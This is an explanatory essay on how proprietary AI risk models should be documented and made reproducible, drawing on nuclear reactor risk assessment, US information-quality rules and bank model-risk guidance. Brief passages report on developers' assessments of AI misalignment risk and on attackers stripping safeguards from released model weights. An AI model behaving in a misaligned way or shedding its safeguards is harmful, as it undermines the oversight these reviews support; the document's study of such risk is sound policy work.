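# Documentation and Reproducibility Requirements for Proprietary AI Risk Models

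## What AI risk models are and who has to review them

An AI risk model is a structured calculation that links what an AI system can do and how people use it to the probability and size of a harm. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, increasingly have to assess such harms because of laws in the European Union and some US states and promises in their own policies. Documentation requirements specify what a developer must record about the calculation, and reproducibility requirements specify how much of it another person must be able to repeat.

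Suppose a developer reports that its new system will add $160 million a year to the world's losses from cybercrime, and that the limit is $300 million. A reviewer, someone who must judge the risk model but did not build it, has to decide whether to believe the $160 million figure. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that data on harm directly linked to AI use are scarce, which makes it hard to test a risk model against events. So the reviewer has to rely on the record of the assumptions, data, expert estimates, code, results and decisions behind the figure.

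### The calculation

Murray and colleagues, who work at the research organisation SaferAI and have tried their method out on cyber attacks, build the estimate from four quantities:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

In an invented example, 200 criminal groups each attempt 5 attacks a year without any help from AI. If 2 percent of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $4 million, the baseline expected harm is 200 × 5 × 0.02 × $4 million, or $80 million a year. When a capable AI system becomes available to them, 40 more groups join in, every group attempts 8 attacks a year, and the success rate rises to 3.125 percent. Expected harm becomes 240 × 8 × 0.03125 × $4 million, or $240 million a year, and the $160 million difference is the main figure the developer reports. *Harmonizing AI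 Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) does the same subtraction for each type of attack and adds up the results.

Every step of an attack has to work, so the success rate is the product of each step's probability of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Five steps that each succeed half the time give the 3.125 percent above. Raising each step to 60 percent increases the success rate to nearly 8 percent and the added harm from $160 million to about $517 million, well over the limit. Each of the five changes looks small by itself, and a reviewer needs the five separate probabilities, not just the total, to find them and ask where each number came from. A documentation standard would treat the 50 percent figure as a key assumption because replacing it with a reasonable alternative could change the decision.

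Each number in the calculation is a parameter. Modellers rarely know its exact value, so they usually enter a probability distribution, which gives a range of possible values and a weight for each. Murray and colleagues ask for a most likely value and a confidence interval, then fit a distribution to them. A computer draws a random value for every parameter, multiplies the values, stores the result and repeats the process thousands of times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of results instead of a single total. A developer can use that spread to support a claim such as "there is a 10 percent chance that annual damage exceeds $1 billion". The wording of the limit therefore matters, because the average can be below $300 million even when one run in ten is far above it.

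If a simulation draws each parameter separately, it also makes the easily overlooked assumption that the parameters are unrelated. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that most current risk models make this assumption, rarely with a justification. Criminals who find that their attacks work will probably attempt more of them, so the success rate and the number of attempts rise together. When two parameters do this, the average of their product is larger than the product of their averages, so a calculation that treats them as unrelated gives too low a result. Correcting this takes more work, because someone has to specify how strongly each pair of parameters moves together, and five parameters form ten pairs while ten form forty-five.

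Parameters come from past incidents, tests and experts, and the choice of source can affect the result more than anything else. Anterola and colleagues adopt an estimate of $500 billion for the world's annual cybercrime losses, with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI figure as a lower bound, which seems right, but a reader who did not know which figure a developer had used would struggle to interpret the result.

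A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. For example, an AI agent may have to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Evaluation scores measure ability, and Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, stress that they are inputs to a risk model, never its output. Modellers have to convert a result such as "completes 20 of the 32 steps" into an estimate such as "raises a criminal group's success rate from 2 to 3 percent". Hardly any data exist for that conversion, so they use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements from experts. The experts typically estimate alone, discuss their reasons and then estimate again.

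### Why the developer builds the risk model

The AI model is the trained system, and the risk model estimates the risk it poses. The risk model may be a spreadsheet or a small amount of code, and much of it concerns attackers, victims and defences. One AI model can need a dozen risk models, one for each scenario. The risk estimate can also change while the AI model stays the same. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 when anyone can use the AI model through a public interface. The factor is lower when only trusted customers have access. It can exceed 1 when the developer publishes the AI model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), since people can then copy the AI model and remove its safeguards.

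The developer usually builds the risk model because it has the evaluation results, the logs of how customers behave and the data on how often safeguards fail. Sometimes it is the only party with access to the AI model. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on the risks of an AI model it called "Model 2", which it used internally and, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), did not plan to release. No outsider could have evaluated Model 2 without Anthropic's cooperation.

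California's frontier AI law, SB 53, reflects the same imbalance. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the law leaves developers to design their risk management and disclose the evidence for it, because they hold much of the expertise, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. Touzet and colleagues outline a similar division of labour as one option among several, in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set beforehand.

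The developer builds and owns the risk model, and may regard parts of it as trade secrets. It also wants to release its product, so the parameters are chosen by the company with the most to gain from a low estimate. This is the main reason for wanting a reviewer. Some outsiders build risk models from public data, but this is not yet a substitute. Anterola and colleagues describe all their cyber parameter values as illustrative, and they found the public evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number.

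### Who reads the record

Four kinds of reader have a use for the record, and they need different things from it.

The internal checker works for the developer but did not build the risk model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in-house specialists draft a periodic Risk Report. The company then collects internal feedback on weak methods and gaps in the analysis before the chief executive and a designated officer approve the report. An internal checker needs the working files, including the code, the individual expert answers and the parameter values the team considered and rejected. Errors are easiest to fix at this stage, but the checker has the same employer as the people who made them.

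A contracted outside reviewer is more independent but usually sees less information. The clearest examples are the reviews of Anthropic's reports by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought it plausible that the AI models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

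METR had been harsher about the February 2026 report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low, and objected, among other things, to how Anthropic had interpreted some of its results. Reviewers need the evidence behind a conclusion to disagree with it in that much detail.

A regulator has to hold many developers to the same limit, so it needs results in common units with common definitions. SB 53, for instance, concerns catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and a developer's rating of "moderate" is hard to compare with either figure. In the EU, the regulator is the AI Office, which receives a Model Report from each developer that has signed the EU's code of practice. A regulator probably doesn't need every file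 in every case, but it does need the power to demand any file when an estimate falls close to the limit.

The public includes researchers, journalists, customers and the people who would be harmed. They make no formal decision, and some of the record could help an attacker, so they will never receive all of it. They need the conclusion, the key assumptions in plain words, and an account of what the reviewers saw and where they disagreed. Even a long public document can fail to provide this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worked through all 186 pages of the August report and was grateful for how much Anthropic had disclosed, but still found many of the supporting claims hard to evaluate as an outsider.

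### Current practice in late 2026

The large developers mainly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes these thresholds as the most common way of deciding which risks are acceptable, with ability used as a proxy for likelihood and severity. Anterola and colleagues compare three companies' cyber thresholds. OpenAI's "High" level, in its April 2025 framework, applies when an AI model removes the bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold, from September 2025, refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but gives no figure. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026 and has no cyber threshold.

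A threshold can be numerical without being a risk estimate. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, has a threshold for AI systems that automate AI research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to run at double its earlier pace, plausibly because of that automation. An outsider could in principle check that figure, but it measures the speed of research, not how likely or how large a catastrophe would be at that speed.

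Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) comes closer to a risk model. Its section on misalignment (roughly, AI model behaviour that a reasonable, fully informed person would object to) divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment confined to particular contexts. For each kind, expected harm is the probability that it occurs, times the harm if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. This has the same form as the cyber calculation, but Anthropic gives the values in words. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, the probability of known misalignment is "high" and its harm "low", while the probability of the unknown, widespread kind is "very low" and its harm is not rated.

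Verbal risk ratings cannot be multiplied, so two careful readers could combine "very low" with "somewhat low" and disagree by a factor of a hundred, and neither could show the other to be wrong. Axios reported that Anthropic had raised its overall misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents, which gives the direction of the change but not its size. Murray and colleagues argue that numbers also make errors easier to see. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, everybody can see that it needs revision, whereas almost any outcome would fit a prediction that damage will rise "significantly". Mowshowitz reasonably replies that the risk formula is true by definition and helps only "if you could measure these things". Nobody can currently measure them for unknown misalignment, and a made-up probability might mislead more than an adjective.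 The case for adjectives is much weaker for cyber attacks, because past attacks can be used to estimate a baseline.

Most published estimates of harm come from outside the companies. Sources include SaferAI's cyber work and the Forecasting Research Institute, which in September 2026 launched a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts made by AI models. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also cites human experts who put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. Forecasts like these cover AI as a whole, so they cannot show whether one developer's system is under a limit.

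There is probably no adopted standard for documenting AI risk models yet, because there is still no agreement on how to build them. Jackson and colleagues reported in September 2026 that the EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, that SB 53 also leaves the details of the assessment largely open, and that experts have not agreed on what the state of the art is. Part of the difficulty is that the methods engineers developed for nuclear reactors assume that one can list the ways a system might fail, which is not possible for a general-purpose AI system working in an open environment. In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called on governments to establish safety and robustness standards for frontier AI that build on the practices already emerging in industry.

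## How reactor operators document their risk models

Nuclear engineers have built risk models of reactors since the 1970s, and proposals for documenting AI risk models often borrow from how the United States reviews these reactor models. The reactor's operator builds the model. Engineers who did not work on it review it against a standard agreed on by the profession, and the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), concentrates on the assumptions that could change its decision. Touzet and colleagues outline a similar division of labour for AI.

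The central document is the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), usually called Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3. The NRC issued the original in February 2004, and its list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, still showed Revision 3 as the newest version in August 2025. The guide applies to light-water reactors, the ordinary water-cooled type. Operators can use another method if it gives the NRC a sufficient basis for its decision. Whichever method they use, holders of a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, must develop a risk model before loading fuel and upgrade it every four years. These rules may change, since ACRS (2026), the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, described a wholesale revision of NRC regulations as under way in July 2026.

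### The risk model and its peer reviewers

Engineers call a reactor's risk model a probabilistic risk assessment. It lists sequences of failures that end in damage to the reactor core and estimates how often each would happen. For example, a hypothetical plant loses grid power once every 25 years, or 0.04 times a year. Each of its two backup generators has a 3 percent chance of failing to start, and the operators have a 10 percent chance of failing to restore power in time. The frequency of core damage from this sequence is 0.04 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1, or 3.6 in a million per year. The full assessment adds up the frequencies of many such sequences, including those that begin with fires, floods and earthquakes.

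Multiplying 0.03 by 0.03 assumes that the two generators fail independently. If one generator failure in twenty has a cause that also disables the other, such as contaminated fuel, the frequency rises to about 9.4 in a million. Independence would then be a key assumption if the limit were, say, 5 in a million.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society jointly publish the standard for these assessments. It sets general requirements for each part of the analysis, with detailed supporting requirements under each. It specifies what an assessment must achieve but not how. The NRC endorses the 2009 edition, with a long list of exceptions and clarifications.

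Peer reviewers check whether the operator has met the standard. They may not review work that they did or supervised, or that their current boss supervised. They must have experience doing this kind of analysis, not just reviewing it. They examine the methods and assumptions, compare the results with those from similar plants, and walk through the plant to confirm that the equipment's location matches the risk model. They judge whether the results are reasonable, but the NRC's list of their tasks does not include re-running the calculation.

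Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, publishes a clause-by-clause table of the NRC staff's positions on the standard. One clause allowed reviewers, who work from samples, to leave some aspects of the assessment unchecked, and the staff thought someone could take this as permission to skip whole requirements. They added that reviewers must examine enough to agree on every applicable requirement, assess whether the assumptions are appropriate, and list the requirements they reviewed. In a clause on using outside experts, the staff changed "should" to "shall" because "should" did not set a minimum. A standard for AI would need the same care, because a developer under commercial pressure will probably treat every "should" as optional.

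Reviewers write up each problem as a finding. A systematic omission means that the operator has failed a requirement, but an isolated mistake does not. Either way, the operator has to fix the problem or show that it doesn't matter for the decision at hand, and document which it did. A separate team can later confirm that the operator has dealt with the findings.

When an operator has done all this, the NRC expects that its staff won't need to review the underlying risk model in detail, apart from an audit. They can focus on the key assumptions and the peer reviewers' concerns. This saves the NRC a great deal of work, but it relies heavily on the industry, whose trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), wrote the peer-review procedure that the NRC endorses. As a partial safeguard, NRC staff may observe the teams that close out findings, or audit their reports.

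### What the documentation has to contain

Position C.1.2.12 of the guide requires documentation with enough information for the results to "easily be reproduced and justified". The operator must reference its sources and keep them retrievable, describe the method for each part of the work or point to a document that does, and give a reason for every assumption. An accompanying table adds interim results to these requirements, in enough detail for a reader to trace the final figure back through them. In the generator example, the interim result is the 0.0009 probability that both generators fail, and a reviewer who sees it might ask about contaminated fuel.

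The NRC treats documentation as one of the technical elements of a risk assessment, alongside the analysis of failures and human error. It considers an assessment incomplete if any of these elements is missing, however good the calculation.

The engineering societies' standard sets out this requirement in more detail for each part of the analysis. Operators have to document the source of each generic failure rate, which of the plant's own records they used, what period those records cover, and why they excluded any data. If they started from an industry-wide distribution and updated it with the plant's records, they have to explain why they chose that distribution. For the final calculation, they have to record the frequency below which the software discards a sequence and show that the total has stabilized. This check matters because a risk model can contain a huge number of very rare sequences,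 and a careless cut-off could discard a noticeable share of the risk.

Operators also have to account for what they leave out. They can drop a hazard such as high winds from detailed analysis if a deliberately pessimistic calculation puts its core damage frequency below one in a million per year. They confirm the basis for this by inspecting the site. In a fire assessment, analysts may stop studying a room whose contribution to risk is small, but they must keep that contribution in the reported total. Without that rule, an analyst could split a large risk into many small ones and leave them all out of the total.

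The NRC asks operators to vary each key assumption alone and then in logical combinations, because assumptions can interact. An operator may be able to skip these tests where it follows a consensus method, meaning one that the NRC has used or accepted for that purpose.

Operators also have to keep the documentation current as the plant changes. They monitor the inputs, control software versions and track the combined effect of plant changes that the risk model does not yet include. They classify each change to the model as "maintenance" or an "upgrade". New failure data entered by the existing method would normally count as maintenance. A method that the plant's reviewed assessment has not used before counts as an upgrade, and the affected part needs a peer review.

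### What stays in the archive and what goes to the regulator

Position C.4 divides the documentation into two types. The operator keeps archival documentation on file for audits and inspections, and sends submittal documentation to the NRC with each application, such as a request to change its licence. The NRC can ask for archived material whenever its review requires it.

| Subject | Kept in the archive | Sent with an application |
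|---|---|---|
| Underlying risk model | Full documentation, detailed enough for NRC staff to understand the basis of the results | Plant changes missing from the risk model, with a sensitivity study showing that they do not matter |
| Conformity with the standard | The process for deciding that the risk model is acceptable, and why each requirement counts as met | Confirmation for the parts in use, a justification for each unmet requirement, and any parts less detailed or realistic than the application needs |
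| Assumptions | All assumptions, with reasons | Key assumptions and approximations, with the peer reviewers' assessment of them |
| Peer review | All results and the resolution of every finding | The resolution of findings that affect the application |
| Changes to the risk model | The process for making changes and a history of them | Upgrades and the results of their peer reviews |
| The application itself | Effect on the plant, full method, scope, details of the calculation and comparison with the limits | A summary of the method, the changes to the underlying risk model and the results |
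| Newly developed methods | Description, assumptions, scope, limitations, data and reasons for choosing them, technical basis, equations and review reports | The same technical material if the method has not passed its own peer review; otherwise the review results and an account of any open findings |

The last row covers newly developed methods, which are developed separately from current practice or change it fundamentally. Before an operator relies on one, reviewers must examine the method itself, apart from its use at any particular plant, and must go beyond sampling. Under the industry procedure that the NRC endorses, an operator may not use a method in a licensing application while the method has an open finding. If the operator cannot close the finding, it can submit the method to the NRC for a decision. An operator that invents its own method may therefore have to send the equations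 and data instead of the summary that can be enough for familiar methods.

### Trade secrets and security

Much of this material is commercially valuable because reactor vendors compete and their analysis methods can take years to develop. Under section 2.390 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 2.390), licensing documents are public unless the NRC finds a reason to withhold them.

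A company that wants part of a document withheld from the public must ask when it submits the document. It marks the passages and attaches an affidavit from a senior official responsible for reviewing such information. The affidavit identifies what the company wants withheld, the grounds for withholding it and the harm disclosure would cause. The NRC then considers whether the company has kept the information confidential, whether companies have a rational basis for doing so, and whether the information is available in public sources. It also considers how much competitors would gain, given what the information cost to develop and how hard it would be to duplicate. Even if the claim holds up, the agency must still weigh it against the public's right to understand the basis of a decision.

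Companies commonly file a complete version for the NRC and a non-proprietary version for the public, with the protected passages removed. For example, the NRC endorses parts of PWROG-19027-NP, which contains the industry's requirements for newly developed methods. "NP" stands for non-proprietary, so anyone can read the requirements. The NRC also wants standards to rest on publicly available documents, because they may support safety decisions.

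Section 2.390 also lets the agency withhold details of a plant's physical protection. Stricter rules limit the most sensitive security information to people who have passed a background check and need it for their work. NRC staff also apply the protections to their own documents. The pages of the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) for Long Mott, a planned Texas plant with four gas-cooled reactors, are marked "Official Use Only – Proprietary Information".

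Trade secrecy limits what the public and competitors can read about a reactor's risk model, but the regulator still receives the complete version. Reactor practice therefore does not justify an AI developer withholding key assumptions from its regulator.

### What carries over to AI

A reactor's design stays largely the same for decades. Reviewers can walk around the reactor, and pumps and valves have failed often enough at similar plants to provide usable failure rates. By contrast, the developer of a frontier AI system may replace the model within months and change its safeguards in between, and data on harm are scarce.

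Reactor risk models differ from AI risk models, but they also contain numbers with little data behind them. The NRC names human reliability as one area where experts have not agreed on a model. It considers extensive peer review particularly important for unusual hazards with which analysts have little experience. Applicants for approval of a new reactor design must describe a risk model of a plant that nobody has built, so they cannot inspect the plant or draw on its operating history. The NRC accepts less detail at that stage, but applicants must still document the model, and the NRC warns that its staff may review it in more depth.

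The traceability rules apply to AI almost unchanged, because they depend only on the risk model having steps. An AI developer can record the success probability for each stage of a cyber attack, keep its sources retrievable, justify its assumptions and list the scenarios it dropped. It can also vary its key assumptions together, which is especially useful for AI because one doubtful view about attackers may affect several parameters.

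AI developers can use the same kind of version control, but they need a different trigger for updates. A four-year cycle would be useless for AI models, so the developer should tie each estimate to a particular version of the AI model, its safeguards and the people who have access to it, and revisit the estimate when any of these changes. Distinguishing maintenance from upgrades would keep the work manageable. Entering a new evaluation score by the old method would be maintenance, while changing how scores are converted into attackers' success rates would be an upgrade and need review.

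Engineers use inspections called walkdowns to check that the risk model describes the system as it actually runs. The practice carries over to AI in part. A reviewer could test whether the filter that blocks dangerous requests is active on every route by which customers reach the AI model. A review based only on documents, such as METR's review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August report, cannot include such a test.

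The requirement to cite data sources still applies to AI risk models, but it lets a reviewer verify less when the source is an expert's estimate. A reviewer can compare a pump's failure rate with the maintenance log. For an expert's estimate, the reviewer can confirm that the expert gave that number and read the reasons for it, but usually has no record to compare it with.

The regulator's light review does not yet carry over to AI. NRC staff can leave most of a reactor's risk model in the archive because peers have already checked it against an agreed standard, which AI still lacks. AI also has fewer suitable peers. Many reactors share similar designs, whereas the people who best understand a frontier developer's system work for that developer or its rivals. Nearly every method for estimating AI risk would count as newly developed under the NRC's definition, so an AI regulator that followed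 reactor practice consistently would ask for the full description of the method, with its data, limitations and equations. It would move to summaries only after reviewers had tested the method and the field had accepted it.

The NRC has faced a milder version of this problem with new types of reactor. In March 2022 it issued Regulatory Guide 1.247, the counterpart of 1.200 for non-light-water reactors, for trial use. The guide has its own standard and peer-review procedure, according to the NRC's *Acceptability of PRA Results for NLWR Risk Informed Activities* (2022). NEI's *Follow Up on Comments Regarding Trial Use Regulatory Guide 1.247* (2024) records that the agency then planned to finalise the guide in 2025 and 2026. Instead, in August 2026, the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026) announced another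 trial. The notice describes the changes to the guide as minimal and announces none to documentation. The staff want to settle the remaining technical questions by testing the guide on actual applications for three years after a public comment period.

An AI standard could start the same way, with provisional rules that developers apply to real risk models. But three years would be too long between revisions, because developers would probably release several generations of AI models in that time.

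## Choosing what a reviewer must be able to reproduce

Regulatory Guide 1.200 calls for reactor operators to provide enough documentation to reproduce their results. A reviewer of an AI risk model could take "reproduce" to mean rerunning the developer's code, rebuilding the inputs from their sources, or having a different team estimate the same harm from scratch. These tests need different material and catch different mistakes. A standard that requires only "reproducible" results lets developers choose the easiest test.

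### Three tests

In a re-run, the reviewer repeats the calculation with the developer's own inputs and code. The reviewer needs the files, the software and the settings of any random sampling. The invented developer reports $160 million a year in added cybercrime losses. If the re-run gives $130 million, the report doesn't match the files. For example, the files may contain 7 attempts per group per year where the report has 8. Such a mismatch usually results from a mix-up of versions, a manual edit or a missing file.

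If the re-run gives $160 million, the reviewer knows where the figure came from but not whether it is right. If a programmer had forgotten to add the 40 groups that AI attracts, the code would have given $120 million, and every re-run would have repeated the error.

In a re-derivation, the reviewer reconstructs the inputs from the cited sources, using the method the developer describes. The reviewer needs the sources and a note of which records the developer used, which it left out and how it turned the rest into a parameter. Suppose the developer took its figure of $4 million per successful attack from a set of insurance claims. A reviewer who averages the same claims and gets $8 million may discover that the developer dropped the largest ones without mentioning it. At $8 million per attack, the added harm is $320 million, which is over the limit. If the reviewer also rebuilds the formula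 from the written method, without looking at the code, they will find the missing 40 groups too.

Successfully re-deriving a value doesn't show that its source is accurate or suits the purpose. A reviewer could confirm that a developer had correctly copied Anterola and colleagues' estimate of annual cybercrime losses and still not know whether to prefer it to the FBI's far lower figure.

In an independent re-estimation, a separate team answers the same question using its own method or judgement. The team needs a precise statement of the question and the evidence that the developer's experts saw, such as evaluation results, but it shouldn't see their answers before giving its own. A mismatch shows that the answer depends on who gives it or how they work, but it doesn't prove the developer wrong, because the second team may be wrong instead. The two teams can then compare their reasons.

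Agreement between the two teams is less reassuring if both read the same papers and relied on the same benchmark. US bank supervisors raised this problem in guidance from 2011, which the deposit insurer FDIC (2024) also published. They warned that a good match between a bank's own model and an alternative could give the bank "a false degree of comfort".

Independent re-estimation is the most demanding test, but a re-run is still necessary. A second team could get a result close to $160 million even if the developer's code contains two errors that cancel out.

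Traceability differs from reproducibility. It means that a reader can follow each number back to the source, person or reasoning behind it, without recalculating it. If a line of code sets a step's success rate to 0.5 without explanation, a reviewer can re-run the code and get the same result, but nobody can trace the number. A reviewer may instead be able to trace the 0.5 to one expert's answer on a particular day and read her reasons, but have no way to reproduce it.

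### How existing rules define reproducibility

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines reproducibility only for model evaluations, as the ability to get consistent results with the same data, techniques, code and conditions. A developer can demonstrate this by having independent third parties review or repeat the evaluation, by securely giving the AI Office enough data, code and documentation, or by using public tools and standards. Because these are alternatives, a developer could show that an evaluation is reproducible before anyone has repeated it.

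The Code does not require the risk model to be reproducible. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm, and describe and justify the results to the AI Office, but the estimate can be a single word such as "moderate". A signatory therefore has to ensure that others could repeat a 32-step test attack on a simulated network, but not the conversion from "completes 20 of the 32 steps" to a criminal group's success rate, which is usually much less certain.

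US federal agencies have had a broader standard since the Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2002) issued guidelines on the quality of the information they publish. It applies to "influential" information, which has a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private decisions. Such information must be "capable of being substantially reproduced". For an analysis, this means that an independent analyst who applies identical methods to the same data would get similar results. This test combines a re-run with part of a re-derivation. OMB tolerates less imprecision for more important information.

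Agencies have to make a reanalysis possible, but they don't have to commission one before they publish. Some commenters wanted OMB to require "confirmation" of results instead. OMB considered this too strict for analyses, because an agency's study of a major rule is often the only formal analysis of its subject. Most AI risk models are probably also the only formal analysis of their subject.

OMB also provides for data and computer models that an agency can't release. It suggests that a qualified outsider could repeat the analysis under the same confidentiality rules as the original analysts, and cites a reanalysis, published by the Health Effects Institute in 2000, of two studies of air pollution and mortality. If the public can't see the data and methods, the agency must apply and document "especially rigorous robustness checks", such as testing whether a statistic changes when the analyst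 chooses another method. In every case, the agency must still disclose its specific data sources, quantitative methods and assumptions.

An AI standard could impose the same condition on developers that withhold data. But robustness checks are weaker than a re-run by an outsider, because the developer chooses which alternatives to try.

The guidelines cover agencies, not companies. In *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act*, Vought (2019), then OMB's acting director, called their principles "sound and relevant" and described the reproducibility standard as higher than simply documenting the data. U.S. Congress' *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025* (2026), a bill now before Congress, would have OMB update the guidelines. The House passed it in February 2026, and the legislation tracker FastDemocracy lists its referral to a Senate committee on 25 February as the last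 action.

In newer guidance, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2025) uses "reproducibility" differently, for consistent results that independent researchers reach through multiple methods. It uses "replicability" for getting the same result with the same methods. A re-run could therefore satisfy the EU's definition and fall far short of OSTP's, which is closer to independent re-estimation. To avoid this confusion, a standard for AI risk models should specify what the reviewer has to do.

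The 2011 guidance for US banks, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 11-7, called for documentation detailed enough that "parties unfamiliar with a model" could understand how it works, its limitations and its key assumptions. This is a lower standard than reproducibility, because someone can understand a calculation in this sense without having the data to repeat it.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the joint change to national banks the same day. The new guidance has only a short paragraph on documentation, which describes its benefits but omits SR 11-7's test of whether a reader unfamiliar with the model could understand it. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely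 for departing from it. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, though KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information on both.

The British supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), sets a much stricter standard. Under its *Model risk management principles for banks*, an independent third party with relevant expertise should be able to "replicate any parameter estimation and model results". This covers both a re-run and a re-derivation, and it is probably the best existing wording for an AI standard to borrow. Reviewers need not replicate qualitative judgements, but they check that the bank made them systematically and documented them properly.

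### Matching the test to the part

A reviewer who re-runs the calculations should get the same results, apart from small differences from random sampling or software. A larger difference means something is wrong, and the developer can usually find and fix it.

Work with experts also involves some arithmetic. SaferAI asked nine cybersecurity experts about one cyber attack scenario and then fitted probability distributions to their answers. To repeat the fitting, a reviewer needs the individual answers, not just the final distribution.

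The reviewer also needs to re-run evaluations to check their scores. This requires access to the same version of the AI model, with the same tools and safeguards. AI models often respond differently to the same prompt, so the reviewer should expect a similar score but not identical transcripts.

A reviewer should be able to re-derive parameters that come from data. If the source is a public report, anyone can do this. If it is the developer's log of customer behaviour, the reviewer needs the log, or at least a way to query it. Re-running the model would be a poor substitute because it uses the parameter without checking it.

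Expert judgement has no underlying source for a reviewer to check. Asking the same expert again mostly tests her memory, so it is more useful to ask other experts, whose answers will differ. Suppose the developer's experts gave each of the five steps of the cyber attack a 50 percent chance of success, and a second panel gives each step 55 percent. The two panels agree closely by the standards of expert elicitation, but the added harm rises from $160 million to about $307 million, just over the limit.

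OMB's principle of tolerating less imprecision when more is at stake doesn't work for expert estimates, because higher stakes don't make experts agree. A rule that demanded agreement would encourage developers to pick experts who already think alike. A standard should instead require developers to report the range of estimates. If the limit falls within that range, the developer should have to explain why its decision would still be sound if the higher estimates were right.

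Re-estimation is also slow. SaferAI's exercise with human experts took eight weeks and cost about $10,000 for one scenario. A frontier developer can easily afford the cost, but eight weeks is a long time before a release, so it makes sense to require a second panel only for key assumptions.

SaferAI also tried language models as estimators. The models' probabilities were reasonably close to the human experts', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were more conservative. Language models other than the one under review could help a reviewer decide which parameters deserve a human panel.

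### Reproducible and still wrong

A risk model can give the same result on every re-run and still be wrong. Samwald and colleagues recognise this problem for evaluations, which must be internally and externally valid as well as reproducible. Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test, and external validity means that they are a suitable guide to how the AI model behaves outside it.

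Banks can also compare their models' predictions with what later happened. The Federal Reserve notes that this comparison helps evaluate expert judgement when a model relies heavily on it. AI developers can rarely make such comparisons, and SaferAI has not yet checked its cyber models against real incidents. An error that a bank would notice within a year or two could therefore go unnoticed for a long time in an AI risk model.

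One critic of SaferAI's cyber models argues that an approach designed to be easy to check may be less accurate than asking experts a simple question. SaferAI asks how likely a given type of attacker is to complete a given step against a given target, with help from an AI model that can solve tasks up to a specified difficulty, and then multiplies the answers. The critic would instead describe the AI model to the experts in detail and ask them directly to estimate the annual damage.

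The critic argues that experts can allow for effects the formula leaves out. If attacks are very profitable, criminals will attempt many more. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and governments may intervene. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software. In the invented example, a re-run would give an added harm of $160 million regardless of these effects. Doubling the number of attempts to 16 per group would raise the added harm to $400 million, while defences that halved the success rate would reduce it to $40 million.

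SaferAI's modellers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. If experts are asked for a total, each may imagine a different scenario, and nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or are answering different questions. An explicit structure shows where the experts disagree and how much each factor adds to the risk. The modellers also cite older research in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates, but accept that it may not apply to their kind of risk model.

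The critic was not persuaded, arguing that experts who agree on every step but disagree on the total must disagree with how the modellers combined the steps. Asking only about the steps would then hide the largest uncertainty in a structure the modellers chose. The modellers concede that they treat the parameters as independent and assume that defences stay the same. They would like to collect both kinds of estimate and check the detailed one against the direct one, but have lacked the time and money.

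The critic's argument seems stronger on accuracy, at least until someone tests both approaches against real incidents. But a reviewer can do little with a total alone. If the developer's experts estimate $160 million and the reviewer's experts estimate $400 million, neither side can find the source of the disagreement without breaking the estimates down. Even the critic wants experts to explain their forecasts, with explicit calculations where possible, because this makes auditing easier.

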